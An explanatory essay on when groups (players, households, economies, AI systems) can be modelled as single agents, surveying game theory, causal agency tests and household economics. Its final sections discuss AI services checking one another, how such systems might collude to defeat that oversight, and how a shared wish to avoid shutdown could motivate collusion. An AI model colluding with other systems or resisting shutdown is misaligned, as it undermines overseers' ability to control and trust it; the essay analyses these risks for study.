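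Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group and works on the mathematics of systems composed of both humans and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). He wants a theory of "hierarchical agency", which would describe agents made up of other agents, such as corporations and their departments.

He requires groups and members to be the same type of object. This rules out a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract isn't an agent. Ordinary game theory seems to fail similarly, because a Nash equilibrium isn't a player. The objects must also represent something like goals and beliefs, and the theory must be able to describe real situations, such as a group that gains agency at its members' expense or a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal.

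Kulveit compares the current state of the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when people had scattered, informal knowledge of conflict from war, gambling and board games. He doesn't claim to have a comparable theory of this subject yet.

### Intent in a single decision

A review of Kulveit's post offers a toy model of when a group has "collective intent". An agent's decision has intent if some belief and some utility function make it the *unique* best option. Under that belief, the world can depend on what the agent decides. To apply this to a group, we treat the members' combined acts as one decision and everyone outside the group as part of the world.

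In the reviewer's example, two people can each show heads, show tails or toss a fair coin. Suppose both toss. Player 1's decision has intent, because she might want the sides to match and believe that player 2 would show the opposite of any side she picked. She would then never get a match by picking a side, but would get a match half the time by tossing. Player 2's decision also has intent, because he might want the sides to differ and believe that player 1 would match any side he picked.

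The pair, however, has no collective intent. When both agents toss a coin, each of the four outcomes has a probability of one quarter, and the pair could have produced any one of them with certainty. As with the coin toss for the cake, no utility function makes such a gamble better than every one of its possible results, so the double toss is never the unique best option.

This explains why the equilibrium of matching pennies, in which both players randomise, was odd. Each player's choice makes sense individually, but no goal for the pair would make that combination the only best one.

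Mutual defection (DD) passes the test because the model allows any utility function, including one that assigns 1 to DD and 0 to every other outcome. CC, CD and DC pass in the same way. If we required a Pareto-respecting function, one that ranks an outcome higher whenever both members prefer it, only DD would fail. The reviewer calls the model "extremely simplistic", and for our purposes it mainly detects members who randomise independently.

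### Agents as mechanisms that respond

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, develop a much fuller test. They worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. Like Dennett, they treat a group as an agent if doing so predicts its behaviour, but they also require the predictions to hold when somebody intervenes in the system.

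The models separate what happens from the mechanisms that determine it. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1's act is something that happens. Player 1's strategy and the rule that turns acts into payoffs are mechanisms. One mechanism can respond to others, as when player 1's strategy depends on the payoff rule and on player 2's strategy. A solution is a setting of all the mechanisms in which each is the right response to the others. If the players choose best responses, the solutions are the game's Nash equilibria.

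To call a mechanism an agent, we have to specify a utility function and a standard of rationality. The mechanism is an agent if its response meets that standard in every context, meaning every possible setting of the other mechanisms. If the standard is best response, the mechanism must maximise expected utility in each context. To establish that player 1 is an agent, we therefore need to know not only that she defected once, but also what she would do if the payoffs were different or player 2 changed strategy.

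This definition would still let anything count as an agent, because every act is a best response for someone who values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and his co-authors therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that behaves differently in at least two contexts. This excludes a program that always defects but includes a player who would switch to cooperating if faced with a large enough fine.

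I don't think this condition removes the whole problem, because it requires behaviour to vary but doesn't restrict the utility function. A weathervane's behaviour varies with the wind, and each of its positions is a best response if all outcomes have the same value. The test is informative only if we specify a less trivial utility function and ask whether the system acts on it.

### Matching the group to its members

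The next step is to compare a low-level model, which contains the members, with a high-level model, which replaces them with a single agent. We need rules for translating both what happens in the low-level model and interventions on it into the terms of the high-level model.

Suppose *y* is an intervention on the members' mechanisms, such as a change in their payoffs. The single-agent model is valid if, for every *y* that we can translate,

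(results of *y* in the members' model), translated = results of (*y*, translated) in the single-agent model

Intervening on the members and then translating the result into the group model should give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the group. The member and group models must also agree when nobody intervenes. For what Jørgensen and colleagues call a *strong* abstraction, every setting of the high-level mechanisms must also correspond to some intervention on the members.

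Their example of a group that passes is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has the actual reward as its goal.

Suppose action A earns a reward 30 per cent of the time and action B earns one 80 per cent of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 and 0.8, so the actor picks B. If the environment changes so that A earns a reward 90 per cent of the time, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices, and the paper proves that this holds for any probabilities in its one-step version of the system. The system therefore has a goal that neither of its parts has. Other researchers had already suggested modelling it as a single agent, but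 hadn't explained why this was legitimate.

Jørgensen and his co-authors also prove that if no member ever responds to its context, the group can't be a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction that keeps distinct everything the group's decision depends on. Two programs that always defect, for example, end at DD just as two rational players do, but they don't form a non-trivial agent by this test. The researchers hope that such results could help assure people that AI systems set to debate each other aren't colluding. This result won't help much with that, because a useful debater has to respond to its opponent.

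### Two players with the same goal

Two players who share a utility function can fail this test for the same reason they can miss the best combination in Hi-Lo. The paper's example is Hi-Lo with the choices labelled 1 for high and 0 for low. Each player gets 2 if both choose 1, and 1 if both choose 0.

A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 and 1. For two separate players, 0 and 0 is also a solution, because neither gains by switching alone. Since the members' model has two solutions and the single-agent model has only one, the pair isn't a collective agent with that utility function under best-response rationality.

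Jørgensen and his co-authors avoid this problem with "first-mover" rationality, in which each player chooses as if the others will see her choice and respond as well as they can. If she chose 0, the other player would choose 0 and both would get 1. If she chose 1, the other would choose 1 and both would get 2. She therefore chooses 1, and the other player does too by the same reasoning. This rules out the worse solution, in which both choose 0, so the pair passes the test.

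This leads the players to the same choices as team reasoning, without anyone asking "What should *we* do?" But the reasoning is odd if they choose at the same time, because neither can respond to the other's choice and they can't both move first. It also requires a single best combination. If both matching combinations had a payoff of 2, one player, reasoning as the first mover, could choose 0 while the other, reasoning the same way, chose 1, and they would get nothing.

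Assuming first-mover rationality doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, just as letting the players move in turn didn't. The assumption removes a bad equilibrium when players want the same thing, but it doesn't remove a conflict of interest between them.

### The test applied to the prisoner's dilemma

The working here is the author's own. The low-level model contains the two players, who each choose a best response to the other, and the intervention is a fine on any player who defects. The high-level model contains one agent that chooses both players' acts.

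Each player still does best by defecting if the fine is below 1, and by cooperating if it is above 2. If the fine is between 1 and 2, each does best by doing the opposite of the other. With a fine of 1.5, for example, a player facing a cooperator gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets −0.5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

We can compare the pair with two candidate agents. One maximises the players' total payoff after fines. The other maximises the potential minus any fines paid, where the potential is 0 at CC, 2 at CD and DC, and 3 at DD.

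| Fine for each defector | What the players do | What a maximiser of total payoff does | What a maximiser of the potential minus fines does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | DD | CC | DD |
| 0.5 | DD | CC | DD |
| 1.5 | CD or DC | CC | CD or DC |
| 3 | CC | CC | CC |

When there is no fine, the two players choose DD. An agent that maximises total payoff would choose CC, so it fails to match the group even before we intervene. Any agent with a Pareto-respecting utility function also fails in this case, because it wouldn't choose DD.

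The agent that maximises the potential does much better. It matches the players exactly if we use only fines below 1 or above 2, and it is non-trivial because it switches from DD to CC. With a fine of 1.5, it is indifferent between CD and DC. A single agent would settle on one of these, but the two players could end at either, so the models have different numbers of solutions, as in the Hi-Lo example.

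If we also allow contracts, the match fails, because the players would sign a contract for CC even though the potential is higher at DD. So whether the defecting pair is one agent depends on which interventions we count. Jørgensen et al. deliberately leave this open, saying that further restrictions on the translation must come from the context. I think that is reasonable for someone who wants a model for a particular purpose. A tax authority that can only change fines could treat the pair as one agent, but a lawyer who can draft contracts would make mistakes by treating them that way.

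The test also leaves out some interventions. The high-level agent has a single joint strategy, so the definition lets us set both players' strategies together but has no high-level equivalent for forcing player 1 alone to cooperate. This is close to Drexler's complaint that a single-agent model omits the possibility of dealing with one member separately.

### Countries as agents

Real groups rarely match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and his co-authors also measured how close a match can be. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

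*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world total. The citizen benefits from domestic pollution, at a diminishing rate, and suffers from the world's pollution. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person.

In the low-level model, every citizen is a player and the votes form a Nash equilibrium. In the high-level model, each country is one agent, with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers reduced citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate changes in the 1,000 citizens' preferences into changes in the five countries' preferences. They then tested whether the high-level model, with these translated preferences, predicted the right amount of pollution.

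They compared three ways for citizens to vote on their country's level of pollution. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the level that maximises their total utility. Under median voting, the median citizen's choice wins. Under random dictatorship, one citizen drawn at random decides. The baseline always predicts that pollution will stay at its level from before the intervention.

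| Voting rule | Error when modelling countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Each error is an average absolute error, summed over the five countries. Treating countries as agents reduces the error by 95 per cent under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism and by about 89 per cent under median voting, but increases it by about 9 per cent under random dictatorship.

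The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result was inevitable, according to the paper. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as a single citizen's, so the country is a maximiser of that kind and the remaining error comes from the network. The median voting result is more interesting because it was not guaranteed.

Under random dictatorship, a country does exactly what its dictator wants after each draw, so it is still maximising a utility function, the dictator's. The high-level model fails because nobody knows in advance whose function that will be. A group can therefore act as one agent in each election without being the same agent across elections.

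The baseline is also easy to beat, since it ignores the intervention. A network could presumably learn to predict pollution directly from citizens' preferences, without assuming that countries are agents. The paper doesn't compare its model with one like that, so the experiment shows that the agent model is accurate under two of the rules, but not that we need it. The agent model does have the further advantage that we can use it to ask how one country would react if another changed its policy.

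Even when each country is an agent, the five together may not act in their members' interests. Suppose five countries have 200 citizens each, everyone's preferences are in the middle of the simulation's ranges, and each country maximises its citizens' total utility. The author calculates that total pollution would then be about 8.3 units, although every citizen would be better off if it were 2.3. Each country ignores the harm it does to the other four, so the countries face a larger version of our two players' problem.

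### Combining the players' options

Kulveit mentions Cartesian frames as a promising attempt at the kind of theory he wants. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a situation as a table. Each row is one of the agent's options, each column is a possible state of the environment, and each cell is the resulting world. Other people count as part of the environment.

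Player 1's frame in the prisoner's dilemma has two rows and two columns:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | CC | CD |
| **Player 1 defects** | DC | DD |

To form the pair, we move player 2 out of the environment and into the agent. The new frame has four rows, one for each combination of acts, and one column, because nobody else is involved. Moving player 2 back reverses the step. Garrabrant and colleagues call player 1 a *multiplicative* subagent of the pair, because the pair's options are the product of its members' options. An agent that has committed to fewer options is an *additive* subagent of its earlier self.

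They prove that we can get from an agent to any of its subagents by first removing some options and then splitting up what remains. In the contract discussed earlier, for example, the pair gives up CD and DC, leaving only CC and DD. Each player then controls part of the remaining choice by signing or refusing to sign.

Cartesian frames meet Kulveit's condition that groups and members be the same kind of object. But as he notes, they are better suited to describing actions than beliefs or goals, and Garrabrant and his co-authors leave probability and a theory of utility for later work. The pair's frame shows that CC is available to the two players if they act as one, but it can't show whether they will do so or whether they would then choose CC.

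### When every member gains by joining

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) come closer to including goals. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and assume that it favours the outcomes it gives high probability. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. Language models are likewise trained to maximise the log probability they give to their training text.

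A group is then another distribution. To form it, we take a weighted geometric average of the members' probabilities and rescale it to add up to 1:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … ÷ *Z*

where the weights β add up to 1 and *Z* does the rescaling. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and turning the result back into probabilities. A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

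Every member can gain if there are at least three outcomes. In one of the author's examples, two agents give outcome X a probability of 0.9. One gives 0.08 to Y and 0.02 to Z, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the group gives about 0.918 to X and 0.041 to each of the others. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360 because the group puts more probability on the outcome they both favour most.

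But they need to agree quite closely. If they gave X only 0.5 and split the remaining 0.5 into 0.45 and 0.05 in opposite directions, each would fall from −0.86 to −1.14.

Lee and colleagues prove that two agents with different distributions can't both gain if there are only two outcomes. The group's probability for each outcome lies between theirs, so if both favour the same outcome, the one who favours it more strongly loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. An ordinary average of the probabilities can't make both gain either, however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues compare averaging to choosing a dictator at random, since each member's distribution decides the outcome with a probability equal to its weight.

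Another result is that an agent may gain by joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, a person may benefit from joining a productive team even though her wish to sleep is less satisfied. A further result is that some agents are so incompatible that no choice of weights would make all of them better off.

This approach uses the same kind of object at every level and gives it something like goals, as Kulveit wants. However, it conflates what an agent expects with what it wants. Someone who is sure it will rain tomorrow may still hope for sunshine. The approach also compares joining a group with getting outcomes according to one's own distribution. In the prisoner's dilemma, the alternative to joining is DD, which neither player would have chosen alone. A player might therefore gain from a contract that fails this test.

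### Must the members be maximisers too?

The LessWrong post *agents which are eu maximizing as a group are not eu* argues, conversely, that a group can maximise expected utility without each of its members doing so.

Its example is two traders who pool their returns. They want to maximise the expected logarithm of their total wealth, which makes them cautious about losing everything. They can't coordinate each trade, so both follow the same rule and make the same kind of trade, but their results are independent.

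Two traders each choose between two trades. Trade A leaves a trader's money unchanged, while trade B multiplies it by either 10²⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, with equal probability. If both choose A, their utility is 0. If both choose B, it is lower, at about −23.4, because there is a one-in-four chance that both are ruined.

If the rule is for each trader to toss a coin between A and B, utility rises to about 5.3, because the chance that both are ruined is only one in sixteen and there is still a good chance that at least one becomes very rich. The mixture is better than A, even though A is better than B. This violates the independence axiom, so no utility function on a trader's own results accounts for the rule that each follows.

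Pooling also leads the traders to bet more. Suppose they can bet part of their money on a fair coin that triples the stake if they win. By the author's calculation, a lone trader who maximises expected log wealth should bet a quarter of their money, while each of two traders who pool their returns should bet about 46 per cent. With enough traders, according to the post, each comes close to maximising expected wealth.

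A commenter asked why growing less cautious meant the traders had stopped maximising expected utility. The reply was that very many traders do maximise it again, but with only a few, the value of a trade depends on its probabilities in a way no ordinary expectation can reproduce. With two traders, for example, the formula multiplies the probabilities of one trader's results by those of the other's, and both sets of probabilities change when the rule changes.

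Whether the traders violate independence depends on what we think each of them is choosing. If player 1 treated player 2's strategy as fixed, she could evaluate her own trades by their expected effect on the log of total wealth, and her choices would satisfy independence. The violation appears only when we evaluate a rule that both will follow, much as twins in a prisoner's dilemma might evaluate the result of both cooperating. The traders can therefore be maximisers in their separate choices, even though a maximiser trading alone would not follow the rule they share.

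## Modelling households, economies and AI systems as single agents

Economists were treating groups as single agents long before anyone devised formal tests for it. The theory of consumer demand is about individuals, but most studies of spending apply it to household data as if each household were one person. This is often harmless. A supermarket predicting how much milk a family will buy next week doesn't need to know who drinks it. Problems arise when someone uses the model to predict the effect of a change inside the group, or to say what would be good for its members.

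### Who earns the money

In the *unitary* model, a household has one utility function and maximises it within its budget. This implies that what a couple buys depends on their total income, not on which of them earned it. Economists call this income pooling.

The economist Pierre-André Chiappori developed an alternative, the *collective* model, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Each partner has a utility function, and the model leaves open how they bargain, as long as the result is Pareto-optimal. The household then maximises

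*μU*_A + (1 − *μ*)*U*_B

much as in Harsanyi's theorem. But A's weight, *μ*, can change with prices, with each partner's income, and with outside conditions such as how easily each could find another partner. A household like this never ends up at its own version of DD, yet it may have no single utility function.

Naidoo (2014), in *The Power of Tests for Pareto Efficiency Within the Family*, gives an example that we can put into numbers. A couple, A and B, earn 100 a week. A wants to spend 20 per cent on shared things, such as heating, and the rest on A. B wants to spend 60 per cent on shared things and the rest on B. A's weight equals A's share of the earnings.

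| Earnings | Shared spending | Spending on A | Spending on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A earns 60, B earns 40 | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| A earns 40, B earns 60 | 44 | 32 | 24 |

In the unitary model, the two rows would be identical.

Real families seem to behave more like this couple. In the late 1970s, Britain replaced a tax allowance that mostly raised fathers' take-home pay with a cash benefit for mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that after the change, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's.

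### Browning and Chiappori's test

A single maximiser's purchases have a less obvious property called Slutsky symmetry. Suppose the price of wine rises by a penny, and the buyer gets just enough extra money to afford the old basket. The resulting change in how much beer they buy must equal the change in how much wine they buy when the price of beer rises by a penny, with the same kind of compensation.

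In a couple, a price change can also shift the partners' weights, which upsets the symmetry in a predictable way. Let *S* be the table of all these compensated responses. In the collective model of a two-person household,

*S*ᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ

Here Σ is symmetric, *u*ᵢ is the change in demand for good *i* when A's weight rises, and *v*ⱼ is the change in A's weight when the price of good *j* rises. The extra term has this simple form because the shift affects every purchase through one number, *μ*. With five or more goods, the data can contradict the formula.

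Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, applied both tests to surveys of household spending in Canada. They rejected symmetry and income pooling for couples, but did not reject symmetry for people living alone. They could not reject any of the collective model's restrictions.

The comparison with single people is the best part of the design. The unitary model fails only for two-person households, whose members can disagree. If symmetry had failed for single people too, the problem might have been the data or the equations. The support for the collective model is weaker, because a test that doesn't reject a model may be bad at detecting its faults.

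### Can these tests detect an inefficient household?

Naidoo lists 20 studies of families, 13 of which support the view that families are efficient, and asks whether their tests could have detected inefficiency.

Suppose the couple in the example don't bargain, and each decides separately how much to put towards shared things. When A earns 60 and B earns 40, A contributes nothing and B contributes 24. Both would prefer A to put in 3 and B to put in 27, but neither gains by being the only one to contribute more. If they swap earnings, B contributes 36 and A still contributes nothing. This household also violates income pooling, even though it misses an outcome both partners would prefer.

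A common test of efficiency compares two outside influences, such as the partners' relative wages and the local ratio of men to women. If both affect spending only through *μ*, their effects must be in the same proportion for every good. For example, if the sex ratio has half the effect of wages on food, it must also have half the effect on clothing. But Naidoo shows that the effects are also proportional for couples who don't cooperate, if outside influences work only by changing how the couple's wealth is divided, so the test can't distinguish these couples from efficient ones.

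Naidoo's most general negative result is for data in which every household faces the same prices. It does not apply to Browning and Chiappori's symmetry test, which uses price changes. Naidoo does not claim that families are usually inefficient. He suggests that what households produce may reveal more than what they buy.

### Farm plots in Burkina Faso

Christopher Udry studied African households, in many of which husbands and wives farm separate plots. An efficient household would put its labour and fertiliser wherever they added most to the harvest, regardless of who controlled the land. For example, suppose a plot's harvest is the square root of the fertiliser on it. Nine units on the husband's plot and one on the wife's produce 3 + 1 = 4, while five on each produce about 4.5.

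In *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household*, Udry (1996) compared plots in Burkina Faso that belonged to the same household and grew the same crop in the same year, controlling for recorded differences between the plots. Women's plots received less labour and fertiliser and had significantly lower yields, about 18 per cent lower according to later accounts. Udry estimated that households lost about 6 per cent of their output by dividing these resources badly. A 1995 estimate of the possible gain from reallocating them was 10 to 20 per cent, so the figure depends a good deal on the method.

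The missing output resembles the gap between DD and CC. A husband could spread some of his fertiliser on his wife's plot in return for part of the extra harvest, and both could gain. Something must stop them, perhaps that each doubts the other would keep the bargain.

Later work supports the finding but complicates its explanation. Richard Akresh confirmed the gap in the same area, and Markus Goldstein and Udry found a similar one between husbands and wives in Ghana. But *Gender, social norms, and household production in Burkina Faso* reports that the plots with unusually high yields belong to household heads, and that men and women who aren't heads get similar yields. On this account, the gap comes from a social institution that gives the head a special role in farming and also helps families with problems of trust and information.

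This changes what a reformer should do, because the newer evidence suggests that younger men's plots need help too, not only women's. It also makes "inefficient" harder to interpret, because an arrangement that produces less than a perfect planner would may still be the best one that family members can enforce. Either way, a unitary model would miss the problem. As Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) point out in *The Economics of the Family*, the unitary model is also hard to reconcile with methodological individualism, the principle that explanations in social science should start from individuals.

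### Two shoppers who contradict each other

A national economy has far more members than a household, but their differences need not average out. Even two people who each spend their own money sensibly can together spend it in a way that no single sensible person would.

Suppose Alice and Bob have 12 coins each. Alice wants six apples above all and spends anything left over on bread. Bob wants six loaves above all and spends anything left over on apples.

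| Prices | Alice buys | Bob buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples 1, loaves 2 | 6 apples, 3 loaves | 6 loaves | 6 apples, 9 loaves |
| Apples 2, loaves 1 | 6 apples | 3 apples, 6 loaves | 9 apples, 6 loaves |

At the first prices, the pair bought the first basket, although they could have bought the second for 21 of their 24 coins. At the second prices, they bought the second basket, although they could have bought the first for 21 coins. A single shopper who chose this way would prefer each basket to the other. No utility function that values more food fits the pair's choices, even though each member is a maximiser and neither has wasted anything. As in the collective model, the pair's implicit weights change with prices, because expensive apples hurt Alice most and expensive bread hurts Bob most.

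In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how far this can go. Their theorem is about *excess demand*, which is the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount they want to sell, at given prices. If everyone maximises utility, total excess demand has a few general properties:

- It changes smoothly enough that there are no jumps.
- Doubling every price makes no difference, because people's incomes come from selling what they own.
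- The total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell.

The theorem shows that consumers' rationality puts almost no other restrictions on an economy's excess demand. For any function with these properties, some economy of well-behaved maximisers, with at least as many people as goods, has exactly that function as its excess demand, as long as prices aren't close to zero. So we can't infer from consumers' rationality alone that an economy has only one equilibrium, or that prices will settle at it.

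The result lets the theorist choose both the consumers' preferences and their possessions. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory does have testable consequences if an economist can observe individual incomes as well as prices and totals. In some special cases, total demand also behaves like one person's demand. In the best known, which William Gorman found in 1953, everybody, rich or poor, would spend an extra coin in the same way, so moving money between people has no effect on total demand. Alice and Bob's situation does not resemble this case.

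### A representative nobody agrees with

Many economic models contain a "representative consumer", one imaginary person whose choices stand for everyone's. Alan Kirman criticised this practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). He argued that a group of rational individuals does not generally behave like one rational individual. Even when the representative's choices match the group's current choices, it may react to a new policy differently from the group. And even if its reactions also match, it may prefer one of two situations when every member of the group prefers the other.

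The last possibility can occur, although it sounds like a mistake. Michael Jerison constructed cases of it in the 1980s, as did James Dow and Sérgio Werlang. In a simple case, Alice and Bob always have equal incomes. Alice values each of her first six bottles of wine at 16 coins and has no use for more. Bob wants the product of the amount of wine and the amount of other things he buys to be as large as possible, so he always spends half his money on each. Their average purchases fit the utility function of a representative consumer at every price and income.

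Wine now costs 1 coin, and each of them has 20. If the price rises to 30, how much money would each need to be as well off as before?

| | Income needed when wine costs 30 |
|---|---|
| **Alice** | 110 |
| **Bob** | 109.5 |
| **Representative consumer** | 112.3 |

At the old price, Alice bought six bottles, which were worth 96 coins to her, and had 14 coins left, so she needs 110 coins to be as well off as before. Bob had 10 bottles and 10 coins, a product of 100, and he needs 109.5 coins to reach that product at the new price. We find the representative's figure by raising the price in tiny steps and adding up the extra cost of the average amount bought at each step.

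If the government gives each of them an income of 111, both are better off than before, but the representative consumer is worse off. An adviser who relied on the representative consumer would recommend against a change that both Alice and Bob want. The error arises because Alice and Bob would need different incomes to be compensated exactly as the price changes, but the calculation for the representative consumer gives them equal incomes at every price. At a price of 16, for example, Alice would need 110 coins and Bob only 80.

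The defecting pair's potential function has the same flaw, since it correctly predicts DD but ranks it above CC. In both cases, a function that describes what a group does is a bad guide to what its members want. However, the two players would both leave DD if they could, while Alice and Bob would not jointly undo anything they do in their market. A representative consumer can therefore misrepresent what a group's members want even when they would not jointly change what they are doing.

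### Could one person be a group?

If groups aren't single maximisers, perhaps individuals aren't either. The philosopher Gregory Kavka suggested in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991) that a person's conflicting desires might relate to one another as separate people do, and so face a prisoner's dilemma within that person.

We can model a person who wants a successful career and a good social life as two agents, one pursuing each goal. The career agent could compromise by letting her leave work at six, and the social agent could compromise by letting her go to bed at midnight. If both compromise, her career and social life both go well. But each agent does better at its own goal by refusing to compromise, whatever the other does. So she works late, stays out late, and is too tired to work or socialise properly.

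A person with conflicting desires, unlike two prisoners in separate cells, can consider all four combinations and choose the best one. But many people know what it is like to be too exhausted to do this. Kavka's comparison works to the extent that the desires control different acts and nothing above them reliably enforces a compromise. For most everyday conflicts of desire, it is probably more of a metaphor.

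Still, it removes the assumption that individuals are real agents and groups are only collections of them. As Jørgensen and colleagues observe, if minds are made of smaller agents, there is no privileged level of agency. The first premise of the argument about the pair, that each player maximises a utility function, is then also a modelling choice, and we can check it as we would for a household.

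### What Drexler infers about AI

Drexler claimed that systems of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. He wanted to widen the range of AI systems that people consider building, and he pictures advanced AI as a collection of services. One might translate text, and another might predict whether a person would approve of a plan. A car could use the second service to steer, drawing on a vast amount of knowledge without any aim beyond the trip. Such services can trivially satisfy the formal conditions for rationality, since each does one bounded task and stops.

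He infers that it would be strange to expect such services to "necessarily or naturally collapse into utility-maximizing AI agents". People could then have competing services check one another, and he thinks arrangements like this may provide much of the solution to AI safety.

The prisoner's dilemma shows that a group of utility-maximising agents need not act as a single agent, but concluding that a particular group will not do so requires facts about that group. Similarly, Yudkowsky's claim that intelligent agents can probably act as one does not establish that a particular group will.

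The dilemma even gives a reason to expect the players to unite. Each gains 2 if both move from DD to CC, so both have a motive to look for a contract, a trusted go-between or some way of reading each other's code. A client who relies on their failure to cooperate has to keep them, like the prosecutor does, from finding any of these.

The client would be safer removing the AI systems' common interest. In matching pennies, whatever one player wins the other loses, so they have nothing to gain by colluding. If a client rewards one AI system for proposing good plans and another for finding faults in them, the rewards can be just as opposed. But this works only if the systems care about nothing except the rewards. If both also want to avoid being switched off, they could again gain by colluding.

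Drexler's further answer to the worry about collusion is that a fixed function can't negotiate or adapt its behaviour to suit another agent. This is less reassuring than it was in 2019. A language model with fixed parameters is a fixed function from text to text, but the text it receives can include another agent's offer and the history of their dealings, so its replies can amount to negotiation. To get the protection Drexler describes, a designer has to restrict what each service sees as well as stop it from learning.

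Drexler accepts that people could assemble services into a single powerful agent, and that the accidental emergence of one "must be a real concern". He expects that researchers will have seen many smaller failures by then and so will be better prepared.

### Agents that nobody meant to build

Lewis Hammond and his co-authors put more weight on accidents. Their report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), discusses whether a network of fairly simple AI agents could come to act as a single agent. They called this speculative and knew of no case among advanced AI agents. The report predates the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which many agents reportedly worked towards a shared goal. To tell whether those agents counted as a single agent, we would need to know how they would have behaved under different circumstances or incentives.

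Agents can cooperate without anyone planning it. One open question in the report, for instance, is whether agents that learned from similar data would be better at reasoning about each other, and so at colluding, even with imperfect information. If so, a client who buys two supposedly rival systems based on the same model may find that they cooperate with each other instead of competing.

People also build collective agents on purpose. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, studied how to give each part of a system a private utility function so that the whole system scores well on a "world utility" chosen by the designer. The simplest method is to give every part the world utility. Wolpert reports that in many experiments, other private utilities did better, sometimes by orders of magnitude. In a large system, a part may find it hard to learn from the world utility because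 it depends mostly on what the other parts do.

Even a good design of this kind doesn't guarantee the best joint result. If every part's private utility rises and falls with the world utility whenever that part alone changes its behaviour, the system's equilibria are points where no part can improve the world utility by changing alone. Reaching a better point may require several parts to change together. The two benefactors with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −2 had this problem, since both cared about the total but could still get stuck at DD.

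Deciding whether a system is one agent doesn't settle whether it is safe. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. According to the report, later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Those programs were competitors, and nothing suggests they were pursuing a common goal, so a regulator who looked only for a collective agent would have missed the danger.

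### What to check first

Before modelling a group as one agent, a modeller should ask what holds its members to their joint decisions. Trust, habit or the courts may bind a couple, and a shared operator or access to each other's code may bind two AI systems. If an agreement depends on one member's goodwill, the modeller should ask what that member would gain by breaking it.

A group can behave predictably without having shared aims, so modellers need to check for them separately. The most useful evidence is what the group does when its members agree. If they all prefer one available outcome and the group keeps producing another, a function fitted to the group's behaviour should not be used to decide what is good for its members. Both the potential function and the representative consumer had this problem. The check can be less strict when the model is only used for forecasting.

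Even members who share an aim have to coordinate. It helps to find out whether they can communicate, whether there is one obvious best combination of acts, and what happens when a member starts from the wrong one. Learning can make coordination harder. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of Q-learning, a method by which a program learns the value of its actions from experience. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learning program is sure to find the best policy, but several with partly conflicting interests can cycle without ever settling.

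Finally, the modeller should change the incentives and see whether the same utility function still fits the group's behaviour. The change should affect the members differently, since a single-agent model is most likely to fail in that case. For a household, that could mean moving income from one partner to the other without changing the total, as Britain did. For a group of AI agents, it could mean changing one agent's reward or letting two of them talk in private.

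Even rules that make honesty each member's best strategy may stop working as intended when different kinds of agents take part. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so each bidder's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. Yet the report on multi-agent risks cites work showing that automated agents' bids can become unstable and drift away from those values. An economist who had tested a model on human bidders would need to test it again on automated ones.
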